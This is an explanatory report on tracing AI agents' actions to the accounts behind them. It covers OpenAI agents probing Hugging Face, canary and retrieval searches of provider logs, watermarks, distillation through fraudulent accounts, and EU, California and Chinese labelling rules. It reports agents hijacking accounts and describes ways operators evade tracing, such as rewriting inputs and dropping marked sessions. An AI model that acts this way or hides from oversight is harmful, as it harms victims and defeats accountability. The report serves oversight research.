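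Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May. According to *再添新线索* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller traced this to two accounts on 13 May. OpenAI replied that its August report had covered that day's events and that it had told Hugging Face privately about the related activity. Neither Wiedermann-Moeller nor OpenAI found that the probing was part of the July intrusion.

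The same report describes a case at RubyGems, which hosts open-source software packages. People familiar with the case said OpenAI's staff learned that their own AI was behind the malicious activity only after an outside safety group, Nightingale Collective, found it. So a provider may need an outside report to recognise its own agents' work, even when it has their records.

Much of this history comes from OpenAI's own account. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved, but OpenAI's investigation process was outside their remit. Another group, Swarm traces, used only public evidence. In September, when it was already publicly known that the agents were OpenAI's, its *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* put the number of agents involved at 700 and described many actions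 that nobody had reported before.

### The attribution gap

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hugging Face case to illustrate a general problem, which is that neither the affected party nor the provider can, on its own, connect an agent's actions to an account. The affected party may know which network addresses the requests came from, which logins they used and when they arrived, but none of this identifies the session behind them. The provider can see its accounts, and its log records what went into the model and what came out, but not what the agent's program then did in the outside world.

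Human attackers are hard to trace for similar reasons, but investigators do catch them by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual cases. They worry that agents can cause incidents faster than several organisations can jointly investigate each one.

Hugging Face's case was easier than most in one respect, because OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, and it cooperated once it understood what had happened. If a customer's agent had done the same thing, the provider would also have had to find that customer among all the others using the same model.

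The time of an action is not enough to identify the agent behind it. If the provider had 10,000 sessions active at that moment, the time only narrows the search to those 10,000. To narrow it further, the provider and whoever saw the effects need something that appears in both their records, such as text the agent wrote or read.

### Searching what the model wrote

Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed searching a provider's stored outputs in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They had built DIPPER, the paraphrasing model that later researchers used to test SynthID, and found that it defeated the detectors of the time. Their remedy, retrieval, works like this:

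1. The provider stores everything its model writes, along with a representation of each output that allows comparisons of meaning, such as an embedding.
2. Someone submits a suspect passage, and the software makes an embedding of that too.
3. The software finds the stored output whose embedding is most similar.
4. If the similarity is above a set threshold, the provider treats the passage as a match.

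A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the embeddings a and b point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Paraphrasing a text changes its embedding slightly but does not change the provider's copy of the original.

With 15 million stored outputs, this method found 80–97% of paraphrased passages and wrongly matched 1% of human-written passages. It can also identify the source more precisely than a watermark such as Claude's, because a match points to one stored output. If the provider kept the session number with that output, it can trace the match to an account.

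The number of false matches grows with the collection, as it does for image fingerprints. Suppose 1% of human passages match something among 15 million outputs, and every stored output is equally likely to cause an accidental match. With a billion outputs, about 49% of human passages would match (1 − 0.99^(1,000/15)). The provider could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more paraphrases. If someone knows roughly when the model wrote the passage, the provider could instead search only the outputs from that hour.

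Sadasivan and colleagues later showed that paraphrasing a passage several times in a row weakens retrieval as well as watermarks. Short, conventional texts are a problem even without rewriting. Most boil-water notices are nearly the same, so a hoax notice might match dozens that the model had written for real water companies.

Agents' tool calls are model outputs, so a provider could in principle search them for a command that a victim had recorded. The search might identify a single session if the command was unusual, but a routine command could appear in thousands. The victim would also have to send parts of its log to every provider it suspected. Hugging Face's log referred to stolen credentials, and the company saw a benefit in being able to analyse it with a downloaded model on its own machines, without any of the data leaving.

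### Giving the agent something to read

Chocron and colleagues instead search the provider's logs of inputs. An investigator puts distinctive content, called a *canary*, where the agent will read it, and the provider looks for the session where it appeared.

Suppose an unknown agent keeps sending the water company's help desk invented reports of contamination:

1. The company reports this to an authority that may make tracing requests, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team.
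2. The authority has the help desk include a made-up case number, WX-58-KRL2, in its next reply. The agent receives the reply at 10:42.
3. The agent's program passes the reply to the model, so the case number enters the provider's log.
4. The authority asks each participating provider to search for that number in sessions active between 10:40 and 10:44.
5. The provider that finds it looks up the session and the account. It can then warn the operator, suspend the account or release the operator's details if the law requires it.

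The search takes place inside the provider, so the authority doesn't see anyone else's conversations. Unlike agent IDs, the method doesn't require operators to register anything in advance.

Using a canary requires a way to reach the agent. If the agent doesn't accept messages, the authority has to guess which site or file it will visit next and place the canary there beforehand. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the canary, but the mistake doesn't implicate anyone else.

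The intruder had gone by the time Hugging Face made its announcement, so it was too late to send a canary. But text that the agent has already read can serve the same purpose if it is fairly long and appeared in no other session at the time. So Hugging Face could have picked a unique line from a file the intruder had opened and asked providers to search for it. The stolen credentials that linked the two investigations worked much like a canary, though no one had intended them to.

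A made-up case number is enough to find an agent if its operator isn't trying to hide. Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they had inserted into conversations, and every random identifier they had placed in responses to a hacking agent. The main difficulty was getting a code to the model, because many agents' programs strip or summarise a web page first. Codes in the page's visible text got through most often. Even when another language model extracted the page's content, each visible code in their results got through more than 60% of the time.

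### Canaries made of meaning

An operator who wants to hide can use a program to reword everything that comes in before it reaches the model, so that the case number never reaches the provider's log. To address this, Chocron and colleagues propose the *semantic canary*, a property of the content that rewording tends to preserve. It might be an angry tone or a habit of speech in a conversation, or the purpose or layout of a web page.

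A single property of this kind, such as anger at a help desk, can't identify the agent because many people share it. So the authority picks a secret set of k properties from a list of n and works all of them into what the agent reads. The provider runs a classifier on every active session to check for those properties, and a session matches if it shows at least m of the k.

If each property occurs by chance in a share q of ordinary sessions, independently of the others, the share that matches by accident is

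P(match) = Σ C(k, j) q^j (1 − q)^(k − j), summed from j = m to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j properties out of k. With q = 12%, a search for one property would flag 12% of ordinary sessions. A search for at least three out of five would flag about 1.4%.

An operator may know the whole list without knowing which properties the authority drew. The researchers' list for conversations had 30 properties, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five. To be sure of avoiding a match, the operator would have to suppress nearly the whole list. But the researchers chose properties that an agent needs for its work. For example, an agent that can't tell whether a customer is angry will probably answer that customer badly.

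### Why the signal has to travel inwards

A watermark in an agent's output travels from the model to the victim. Someone there with the key can learn which model wrote the text, but the account is in the provider's records, and the watermark doesn't indicate where in them to look. A canary goes the other way, from the victim into those records, where it ends up beside an account number. Chocron and colleagues think watermarks can't trace agents because of this difference in direction, not because they lack robustness.

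They slightly overstate this as a limit on all watermarks. A provider could give each account its own key or hide a reference number in the text, although Anthropic has chosen not to. The victim would still need marked text to examine. An agent that deletes files or moves money may leave none, but it has to read something to find the files.

The two searches also need different records. The logging measure in the European Commission's code covers only a model's outputs. A provider that logged only these could search for a suspect passage, but not for the help desk's case number.

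### How well it worked

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries on three kinds of agent. One held conversations, one collected web pages and one tried to solve hacking exercises. These are the results with five properties (k = 5):

| Content the agent read | Properties needed for a match | Found without rewriting | Found after generic rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False positives |
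|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber sessions | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Generic rephrasing did little to reduce detection, except in conversations. Requiring two properties instead of three would have raised the detection rate for rephrased conversations to 97.6%, but it would also have raised the false positive rate to 14.2%.

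In the targeted rewriting, the operator knew the full list of properties and replaced every one it found. This cut detection to 19.2% in conversations but hardly affected it on web pages. Each property shows in fewer places in a conversation than on a web page. A page's purpose, for example, shows in its headings, menus and main text, so a rewriter that changes one of these may leave the others unchanged.

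Chocron and colleagues argue that such rewriting also hurts the operator, and they have some evidence. In a test that used nine properties in conversations, targeted rewriting made messages more than twice as long and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers, but the provider still found 84.7% of the marked conversations. The researchers did not measure how much the operator was hurt by the evasion that brought detection down to 19.2%.

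The agent solved 46% of the hacking exercises when there were no canaries. In separate runs, it solved 39% with six properties and 31% with seven, and targeted rewriting cut these rates to 17% and 9%. Part of the drop came before any rewriting, so the canaries may have made the exercises harder. If so, an authority that put canaries on pages that innocent agents also read could hinder those agents too.

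An operator could go further and have its agent abandon any session that shows enough of the listed properties. This prevents a match, but ordinary sessions contain those properties too. The agent would have had to drop 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of unmarked web pages and 43% of unmarked hacking sessions under settings chosen to keep the provider's false positives low. A scammer who talks to hundreds of people would notice that loss, but an operator with one valuable target might be willing to wait.

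The detection rates may be somewhat too high. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more to work with, and the researchers did not compare them at equal length. A language model generated all the conversations. The false positive rate for hacking sessions is based on only 150 unmarked sessions, so one more false positive would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

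### From 10,000 sessions to one account

The provider applies the 1.5% false positive rate to every session active in the time window, so if there are 10,000, about 150 will match by accident. The right session will also be on the list 96.4% of the time, but a session picked from the list at random has less than a 1% chance of being the right one. At the false positive rates for web pages and hacking sessions, there would be about 1,060 and 360 false matches, respectively. With a million active sessions, even the 1.5% rate would produce 15,000 false matches.

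Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for the provider's staff to review, which is a reasonable use. Suspending every account on the list would punish about 150 uninvolved customers to stop one who was involved.

If the agent is still active, the authority can repeat the test with a new secret set. If accidental matches in the two rounds are independent, about 2 of the 150 false matches would remain, and the right session would pass both rounds about 93% of the time. But long or varied conversations would probably match by accident more often than others, so more than two false matches might remain.

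Stricter settings also shorten the list. When a match required at least six of nine properties, the false positive rate for conversations fell to 0.20%, but the provider found only 79% of the marked ones. If the operator isn't hiding, a random case number avoids the problem because almost certainly no other session will contain it.

The protocol's risk to users depends heavily on who requests a search and who carries it out. An authority could put a canary on a political website and ask a provider which accounts had used AI to read it. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised parties with a legitimate reason and have providers log and audit each request, but these rules protect users only if someone enforces them.

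The protocol also relies on the provider being honest and keeping each request secret from the operator. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the provider and the operator were the same company. Since Hugging Face didn't know which model the intruder used, the authority would have had to send its request to every participating provider, and OpenAI would have had to search its internal research runs as well as its customers' sessions. The protocol doesn't ensure that a provider searches both.

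### Watermarks in an agent's choices

Another proposal puts the watermark in the agent's actions. An agent often has several equally good next steps. For example, an agent comparing three water suppliers can open their pages in any order. A secret key can determine which order to favour, and someone with the key can later check whether the agent's choices follow the pattern more often than chance would explain.

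*Agent Guide* (2025) marks an agent's behaviour by shifting the probabilities of its broad decisions, such as whether to share a post or comment on it, without changing how it carries them out. In simulations of social media, it detected marked agents with few false positives. *AgentMark* (2026) instead asks the agent to state how likely it is to take each possible step, then uses a key to choose a step in a way that preserves those probabilities on average. Its marks can carry an identifier, which the researchers recovered even from incomplete logs in simulated household, tool-use and social tasks. They reported that the agents performed about as well as they did without the marks.

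Avoiding a general preference matters more for actions than for words, because a poor choice early in a long task can affect every later step, while a slightly unusual word rarely does harm.

The main constraint is the number of choices the agent makes. If each choice is between two equally good actions and the mark raises the share of favoured ones from 50% to 70%, the score, calculated as for the green list, reaches 4 after 100 choices. A model can write 100 tokens in a few seconds, but many agents finish a task in 20 steps, which would give a score of only 1.8 even if every step offered a real choice.

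Hugging Face eventually reconstructed about 17,600 of its intruder's actions, or about 25 for each of the 700 agents if spread evenly. If all the agents had shared one key, an investigator could have pooled their actions, and the result might have pointed to OpenAI. If each agent had its own key and every action was a free choice, a typical score would have been about 2, which an unmarked agent reaches by chance about 2% of the time. Across 700 keys, around 16 would reach that score by chance.

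The investigator also needs to know what else the agent could have done at each step. A victim's log shows the page the agent opened, but seldom the alternatives the agent considered. The agent's own runtime could record them, but an investigator with access to that log would usually already know whose agent it was.

Someone also has to build in the watermark. A company could do this for agents it runs itself, as OpenAI could have done for its evaluation. A criminal who writes the program around a hosted model has no reason to add one, and the model's provider can't easily add it instead, because the provider sees the model's requests but doesn't control how the program chooses among them.

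## Where does oversight of the actor fail, and what does it cost?

Oversight of the actor fails when the recorded account does not belong to whoever was behind the action, or when nobody outside the operator's organisation keeps a record. Fuller records can prevent some of these failures, but they also store more of people's conversations and give more power to whoever holds the records.

### One customer with thousands of accounts

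Even a successful search of a provider's logs usually ends at an account, and one organisation can have a great many of those.

*Distillation* means training one model on another model's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covertly training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

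Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, for a total of about 16.55 million. Spread evenly, that is about 690 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A single request could also look harmless. Anthropic detected the campaigns only when it compared accounts and found near-identical requests, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

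In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
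| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The daily averages assume that the first two counts cover all 92 days. The totals are a poor guide to relative scale, because DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. Anthropic's figures for Zhipu are also hard to reconcile. It attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June and says that most of them served to clean up copied outputs, but it counted only 770,609 going through the cleaning step it describes. There may have been other cleaning steps.

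Outsiders can check Anthropic's arithmetic but not the underlying counts, because Anthropic holds the records. It also competes with the companies it accuses. The first three companies it accused had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In an advisory of 8 September, US agencies separately accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

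Some of the identities were stolen rather than invented. Anthropic says that the resellers who supply such accounts often use stolen access keys, so a log may attribute a stranger's requests to a legitimate company. It also reports that Moonshot silently passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed Claude's answers to the customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts with fictitious holders, or fewer than six requests per account per day.

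Banning accounts one at a time does little against this. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account correctly linked to one company could also be serving others. Agent IDs would have the same weakness unless someone checked the identities behind them.

### Models that run on the operator's own machines

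If an operator downloads a model and runs it privately, no provider has a log to search or an account to suspend. Operators can have good reasons to do this. Hugging Face, for example, did it to keep sensitive data in-house when it analysed its intruder's log. Running a model privately would protect an intruder's records just as well.

Distillation can widen this gap. Anthropic points out that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained on its answers, and several of the companies it accuses publish models that anyone can download. Once someone downloads such a model, neither Anthropic nor the company that trained it can see how they use it.

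Marks don't solve the problem either, because the operator can run the model without a watermarking method such as a green list or SynthID, and paraphrasing weakens even a mark trained into the model.

The services that the agent contacts hold the best remaining evidence. A bank, a website or a code host can log each request and refuse those without an ID it trusts. If the operator rents the computer, the rental company may have a billing record. But an agent that writes 500 hoax letters on a home computer contacts no service, so the first record outside that computer might be the postmark on the letters.

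### Tasks divided between companies

The Zhipu case included a task that no single company's logs would have shown in full. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers built hacking exercises from public data, had another leading US company's model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. The other company would have seen a customer solving security exercises and Anthropic would have seen one grading them, both of which teachers and security firms do every day.

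Anthropic did piece the two halves together, and says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies. Such cooperation has to work every time. If a task passes through four companies and each has a usable record in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four records exist only 41% of the time, and someone still has to realise that they belong together.

A company can also obtain a model's answers without querying the model. Anthropic reports that data vendors sold SenseTime transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. The log of those exchanges would lead to the people who asked the questions, and they may not have known that anyone was selling their conversations.

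### An agent that looks like its user

Suppose Maya, the water company's manager, asks an assistant in her browser to buy bottled water on Amazon. The assistant uses her computer and account. Unless it identifies itself, Amazon's log will show that Maya bought the water.

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been fighting since 2025 over the assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the assistant as a human user to get past technical barriers, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising.

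Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, a judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site. An appeals court suspended that order within days (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026) and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeals court reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. It covers access under this law and a similar California one, on the facts before the court, and leaves open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

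On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, according to the legal writer Yona. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

The ruling doesn't stop Amazon from setting rules for its own users, including a ban on shopping through agents. To enforce such a ban, Amazon would have to know which visitors were agents. It could guess from the speed and pattern of clicks, but it might lock out a fast human shopper or someone who uses accessibility software.

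### Who should answer for what an agent does?

The argument for holding users responsible is strong. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the Amazon case, considers the ruling legally and technically right because users operate the tool. Maya chose the goal, supplied the login and received the water. The rule also ensures that a person answers for the action, as the Linux kernel project does by letting only humans sign off on code. If developers had to answer for every click, they would have a reason to watch and restrict everything their users did.

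But this rule can expose users to legal claims. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users instead. He also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. As he understands it, the company kept helping the brokers after it handed over the software, for example by routing purchase requests through its own internet addresses. A developer that does enough of the work may therefore become the responsible party, but nobody yet knows how much work that takes.

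In *The Oversight Fallacy* (July 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh object to treating the user as the safety mechanism. They quote OpenAI's assurance to users of its agent that "you're always in control". They argue that a person who gives an agent a goal also hands over judgment about how to reach it. To supervise that judgment, the person must understand the system, see what it is doing, be able to direct it and step in before the damage spreads. Developers tend to supply a pause button but neglect the knowledge needed to use it. Users then become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they couldn't have prevented.

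Two of their examples show how hard the supervision is. In one, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a quiz question about presidents' birthplaces. The log was 7,230 words long, about half an hour's reading. In the other, biologists asked an agent to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. The agent used the speed of a single fly instead, which happened to be close enough to the average for the answer to pass. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

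This fieldwork followed specialists who were deliberately testing agents, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users miss mistakes, though they would probably miss more than the specialists did. More reliable agents may help less than expected, because people check less carefully when a system is usually right.

Passi and Singh want developers and the organisations that deploy agents to share the responsibility. That seems fairer than assigning every action to the user, but it requires records that show what each party did. If Maya told the agent to ignore a safety recall, she should answer for it. If she set a limit of $5,000 and the agent spent $50,000, the developer or her employer should have to explain why the limit failed. If she clicked "approve", her responsibility may depend on what the screen showed her, so the log should keep the approval message as well as the click.

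### What the records reveal about people

While investigating the copying of Claude, Anthropic obtained data about people who had never been its customers. Anthropic reports that the relayed requests contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. One engineer's requests exposed working credentials for several large Chinese companies. Anthropic blames the companies that relayed the data, which is reasonable if its account is right. The episode also shows how much a provider can read when it looks for misuse.

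It can also choose what to publish. Anthropic described a user who had asked for an analysis of one person's movements from surveillance footage, and judged that the user probably had links to the Chinese military. The public has an obvious interest in that disclosure, but the user had no chance to dispute it, and readers can't check the evidence.

Better identification also reduces anonymity. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. This makes false accounts more expensive, but it could also force someone with a good reason for anonymity, such as an employee asking how to report their employer, to choose between giving a name and losing access.

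False accusations become more likely when people use someone else's identity. If a thief uses the water company's access key to write hoax notices, the provider's records will list the company as the source. The more people trust those records, the harder it will be for the company to convince them that it didn't write the notices.

### Watermarks that can follow a user

Marks can create some of the same privacy problems. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) argue in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* that even a watermark containing no name or number can let someone follow a user from one output to the next. This can happen when the provider gives each account its own secret key.

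Their threat model (who might do this and with what access) covers two kinds of observer, neither of whom interferes with the AI model or alters its output.

An *internal observer* can run the detectors and knows which key belongs to which account. This may be the provider, or a police force that the provider has helped. To find the source of a text x, the observer tests it with every account's key k_e and picks the account e with the highest score:

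ê(x) = arg max D(x, k_e), over all accounts e

The observer accepts the result only if the score also passes a threshold for that key.

An *external observer* has no keys or detectors, but collects outputs that people have published under known names and trains a classifier to recognise the pattern each key leaves. The observer then uses the classifier to guess who produced a later, anonymous output.

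Aremu and colleagues tested nine text watermarks and three image watermarks with up to 16 accounts. All the accounts used the same prompts, so subject matter couldn't reveal which account produced an output. The internal observer identified the right account for at least 96% of outputs with every watermark, at a false positive rate of 1% per key.

A real provider has far more than 16 accounts. With a million keys, a 1% false-match rate would produce about 10,000 accidental matches for each text, so the threshold would have to be much stricter. Long, unedited text could meet it. In the earlier example, 140 of 200 tokens were green, and a wrong key would produce a count that high less than once in 50 million tries. After the paraphrase cut the count to 110, about 90,000 of the million keys would reach that count by chance.

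The external observer did worse but still beat chance. With 4,000 known texts per account, the classifier picked the right one of 16 accounts for 73.0% of texts marked with a green list, compared with 6.25% for guessing. With 100 texts per account, accuracy was only 11.3%. For one image watermark, Tree-Ring, accuracy was 91.0%, although the accounts there differed in the watermark's settings as well as its key.

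Few people publish 4,000 AI-written texts under one name, which would take more than a year at ten a day. The researchers also tested only one text method and one image method from the outside, and did not test edited outputs. A newsroom or a company might publish enough for an outsider to track it, but the experiment doesn't show that this would work for typical users.

An observer who uses a classifier to work out who wrote a text could accuse the wrong person. When Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise one account, it identified all 100 of that account's texts but also attributed 48 of 1,500 other texts (3.2%) to it. At those rates, if the account had written 10 of 10,000 anonymous posts, the classifier would flag those 10 and about 320 others.

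When all the accounts shared one key, the external observer's accuracy fell to near chance. This supports Anthropic's decision not to have Claude's watermark identify users. But an investigator with a marked hoax notice can learn nothing from the watermark about the account that produced it, and has to rely on the provider's logs.

Aremu and colleagues argue that a separate watermark key for each account is useful even though a provider can already identify users from its logs, because the logs stay with the provider while the watermark remains in the text wherever it goes. An authority that kept the keys after an investigation could go on recognising the same people's writing for as long as those keys remained in use.

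### Safeguards and what they give up

*Pseudonymous identifiers* let a supplier see that agent 7F3 placed an order, while only a registry records that 7F3 belongs to Maya. The supplier can complain or block the agent without learning her name. But a permanent pseudonym links everything her agents do, and one delivery to her home could reveal who she is. Giving her a new pseudonym for each service prevents this, but it also hides patterns across services, which would have helped the reseller that, according to Anthropic, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

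Providers can apply similar ideas to watermark keys. If a thousand accounts share a key, a match narrows the search to those thousand, and the provider needs its logs to narrow it further. If each account gets a new key every month, an outsider would have to collect about 130 known texts a day to reach 4,000 before the key changed. Aremu and colleagues, who tested neither measure, caution that changing keys offers no protection against anyone who can see which old and new keys belong together.

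*Disclosure only on authorised request* keeps names sealed until a court or another approved body asks for them. This takes time, which matters when agents act quickly. In the Hugging Face case, a legal request might have taken longer than the whole attack. Restricting access to the names also doesn't control how approved people use them. The provider could keep the keys, run the search itself and release only the answer, as in the protocol of Chocron and colleagues, but then everyone has to trust that answer.

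*Short retention* limits what a thief, an employee or a government can take, but it also destroys evidence of anything discovered late. OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face on 13 May, and the two companies compared notes on 20 July. If either had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost its records of the probing by 12 June. A provider could delete the conversations and keep only their hashes. Someone with a saved copy could then prove that it was genuine, but nobody could search the hashes for a paraphrase or find out what an agent had read.

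*Outside audit* addresses the power of whoever holds the records. Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting an agent, organisations insist on access to incident logs, independent review, and clear retention and disclosure rules, so that they don't depend on the seller's goodwill after something goes wrong. A small water company may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, or the money to use them. Auditors are also limited by what they may examine, as the staff from METR and Redwood Research were at OpenAI. Wider access would make audits more useful, but it would also let another organisation read users' conversations.

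## Do current laws attach duties to outputs or to systems?

Most rules now in force on the origin of AI content attach duties to outputs. The EU's AI Act also requires many AI systems, including agents, to tell people they are AI. Its logging duties cover only high-risk systems and don't start until December 2027, so it does not require the operator of an ordinary agent to record what the agent does.

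### What Article 50 covers

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, and to make the marks detectable. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave providers until 2 December 2026 to bring systems already on the market into compliance. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

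The duty concerns how content was made, not who made it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that providers should not process information about the creator for marking or detection. Anthropic's decision to keep account details out of Claude's watermark therefore fits EU policy. Investigators will usually be unable to trace content to an account through a legally required mark.

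The guidelines also exempt much of what AI systems produce. Grammar corrections and translations do not need a mark, but summaries do, as do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. If Claude translates the water company's notice into Spanish, it leaves a watermark that the law does not require. Source code is exempt too, including comments that are integral to it, as are messages between agents that no person will see.

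### Why the code of practice requires two layers

Article 50(2) requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The experts who drafted the European Commission's code of practice, published in June 2026, concluded that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for most content. Credentials are easy to read but also easy to lose. Watermarks last longer, but detecting them usually requires the provider's own tool.

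Signatories therefore apply both. The code doesn't name a standard for the signed metadata, though IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets its criteria. A company may use a single technique if it can prove to regulators that the result is at least as good.

The marking required for text depends on its format. A PDF or Word file can carry metadata, but words pasted into a message can't, so a watermark alone is enough for pasted text. Text of up to 200 tokens is exempt only from the watermark. A 100-word boil-water notice would therefore need a signed statement of its AI origin if the system exported it as a PDF, but no mark if someone copied it from a chat window.

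Signatories may add fingerprints or logs, but may not rely on them alone. The code mentions privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of running these methods at scale. It also lets users control what the provider logs and how long the logs are kept. That is a sensible privacy rule, but it makes the logs weak evidence against a user who wants to hide something.

Detectors must be free, although companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. If the public may see the content, the public must have access to the detector. The exception is detectors for watermarks in pasted text, which a company may restrict to verified experts, as Anthropic does, because they are less reliable. Companies must delete uploaded content as soon as the check is finished.

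### Who signed, and who did not

Since the end of July, the European Commission's (2026) list has grown to 95 signatories of the section on marking and 192 of a second section, for organisations that publish AI content. Some signed both. The signatories of the marking section include the large US companies named earlier and the AI developers Mistral and Cohere, but not xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

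A company that stays out of the code must still comply with Article 50. It has to show regulators that its own methods are adequate, and the guidelines suggest that it compare them with the code measure by measure.

WITNESS (2026) objected that an earlier draft of the guidelines would let determined disinformation actors operate with "zero friction". It wanted developers of base models to build in marking during training, and sites that host models to make sure the marking stayed in place. The final guidelines only encourage companies that release a model, rather than a finished system, to do something like this. The objection still holds for anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately. But trained-in marks survive paraphrase badly, so the remedy would add only a little friction.

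### California and China

California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. A later law, AB 853, delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which have applied since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on content that might mislead the public and hidden labels in the file's metadata.

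| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| What the hidden mark must convey | That AI made or altered the content | The provider, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier | That the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code, and a content number |
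| Removal by users | The Act has no general ban; signatories of the code forbid tampering with metadata in their terms of use | No general ban | Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label |
| Removal tools | Signatories may not sell or promote them | No general ban | Nobody may supply tools or services for malicious removal |
| Platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | From 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data | Must check metadata and label content that is, or may be, synthetic |

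California relies mostly on the provider to prevent removal of the hidden mark. The provider must make the mark permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. If another company licenses the system and disables the marking, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. China bans people from removing the label, but enforcing the ban requires finding the person who removed it, and an unlabelled file provides little evidence of who that was.

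The identifiers in the California and China columns could point back to a provider's records, if the provider kept any. Under China's measures, a provider may agree to a user's request for content without the visible label, but it must first explain the user's own labelling duties and then keep, for at least six months, a record of who received the content. This rule about outputs also creates a record of the actor when the visible label is omitted.

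### When a system has to identify itself

Article 50(1) attaches a duty to the system. If an AI system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI. Neither a line in the terms and conditions nor an invisible watermark is enough.

For agents, the European Commission's guidelines go further than the wording of the article, requiring an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will interact with people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent might do this with a label at the top of an email or a credential from one of the EU's digital identity wallets.

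The guidelines are the closest thing in EU law to a 2026 rule on agent identity, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. The duty to name the person behind the agent may not survive a challenge, because the article itself mentions only that people are interacting with an AI. Even if the water company complied fully, a supplier would learn only that it was dealing with an AI agent acting for the company, not which of the company's agents it was.

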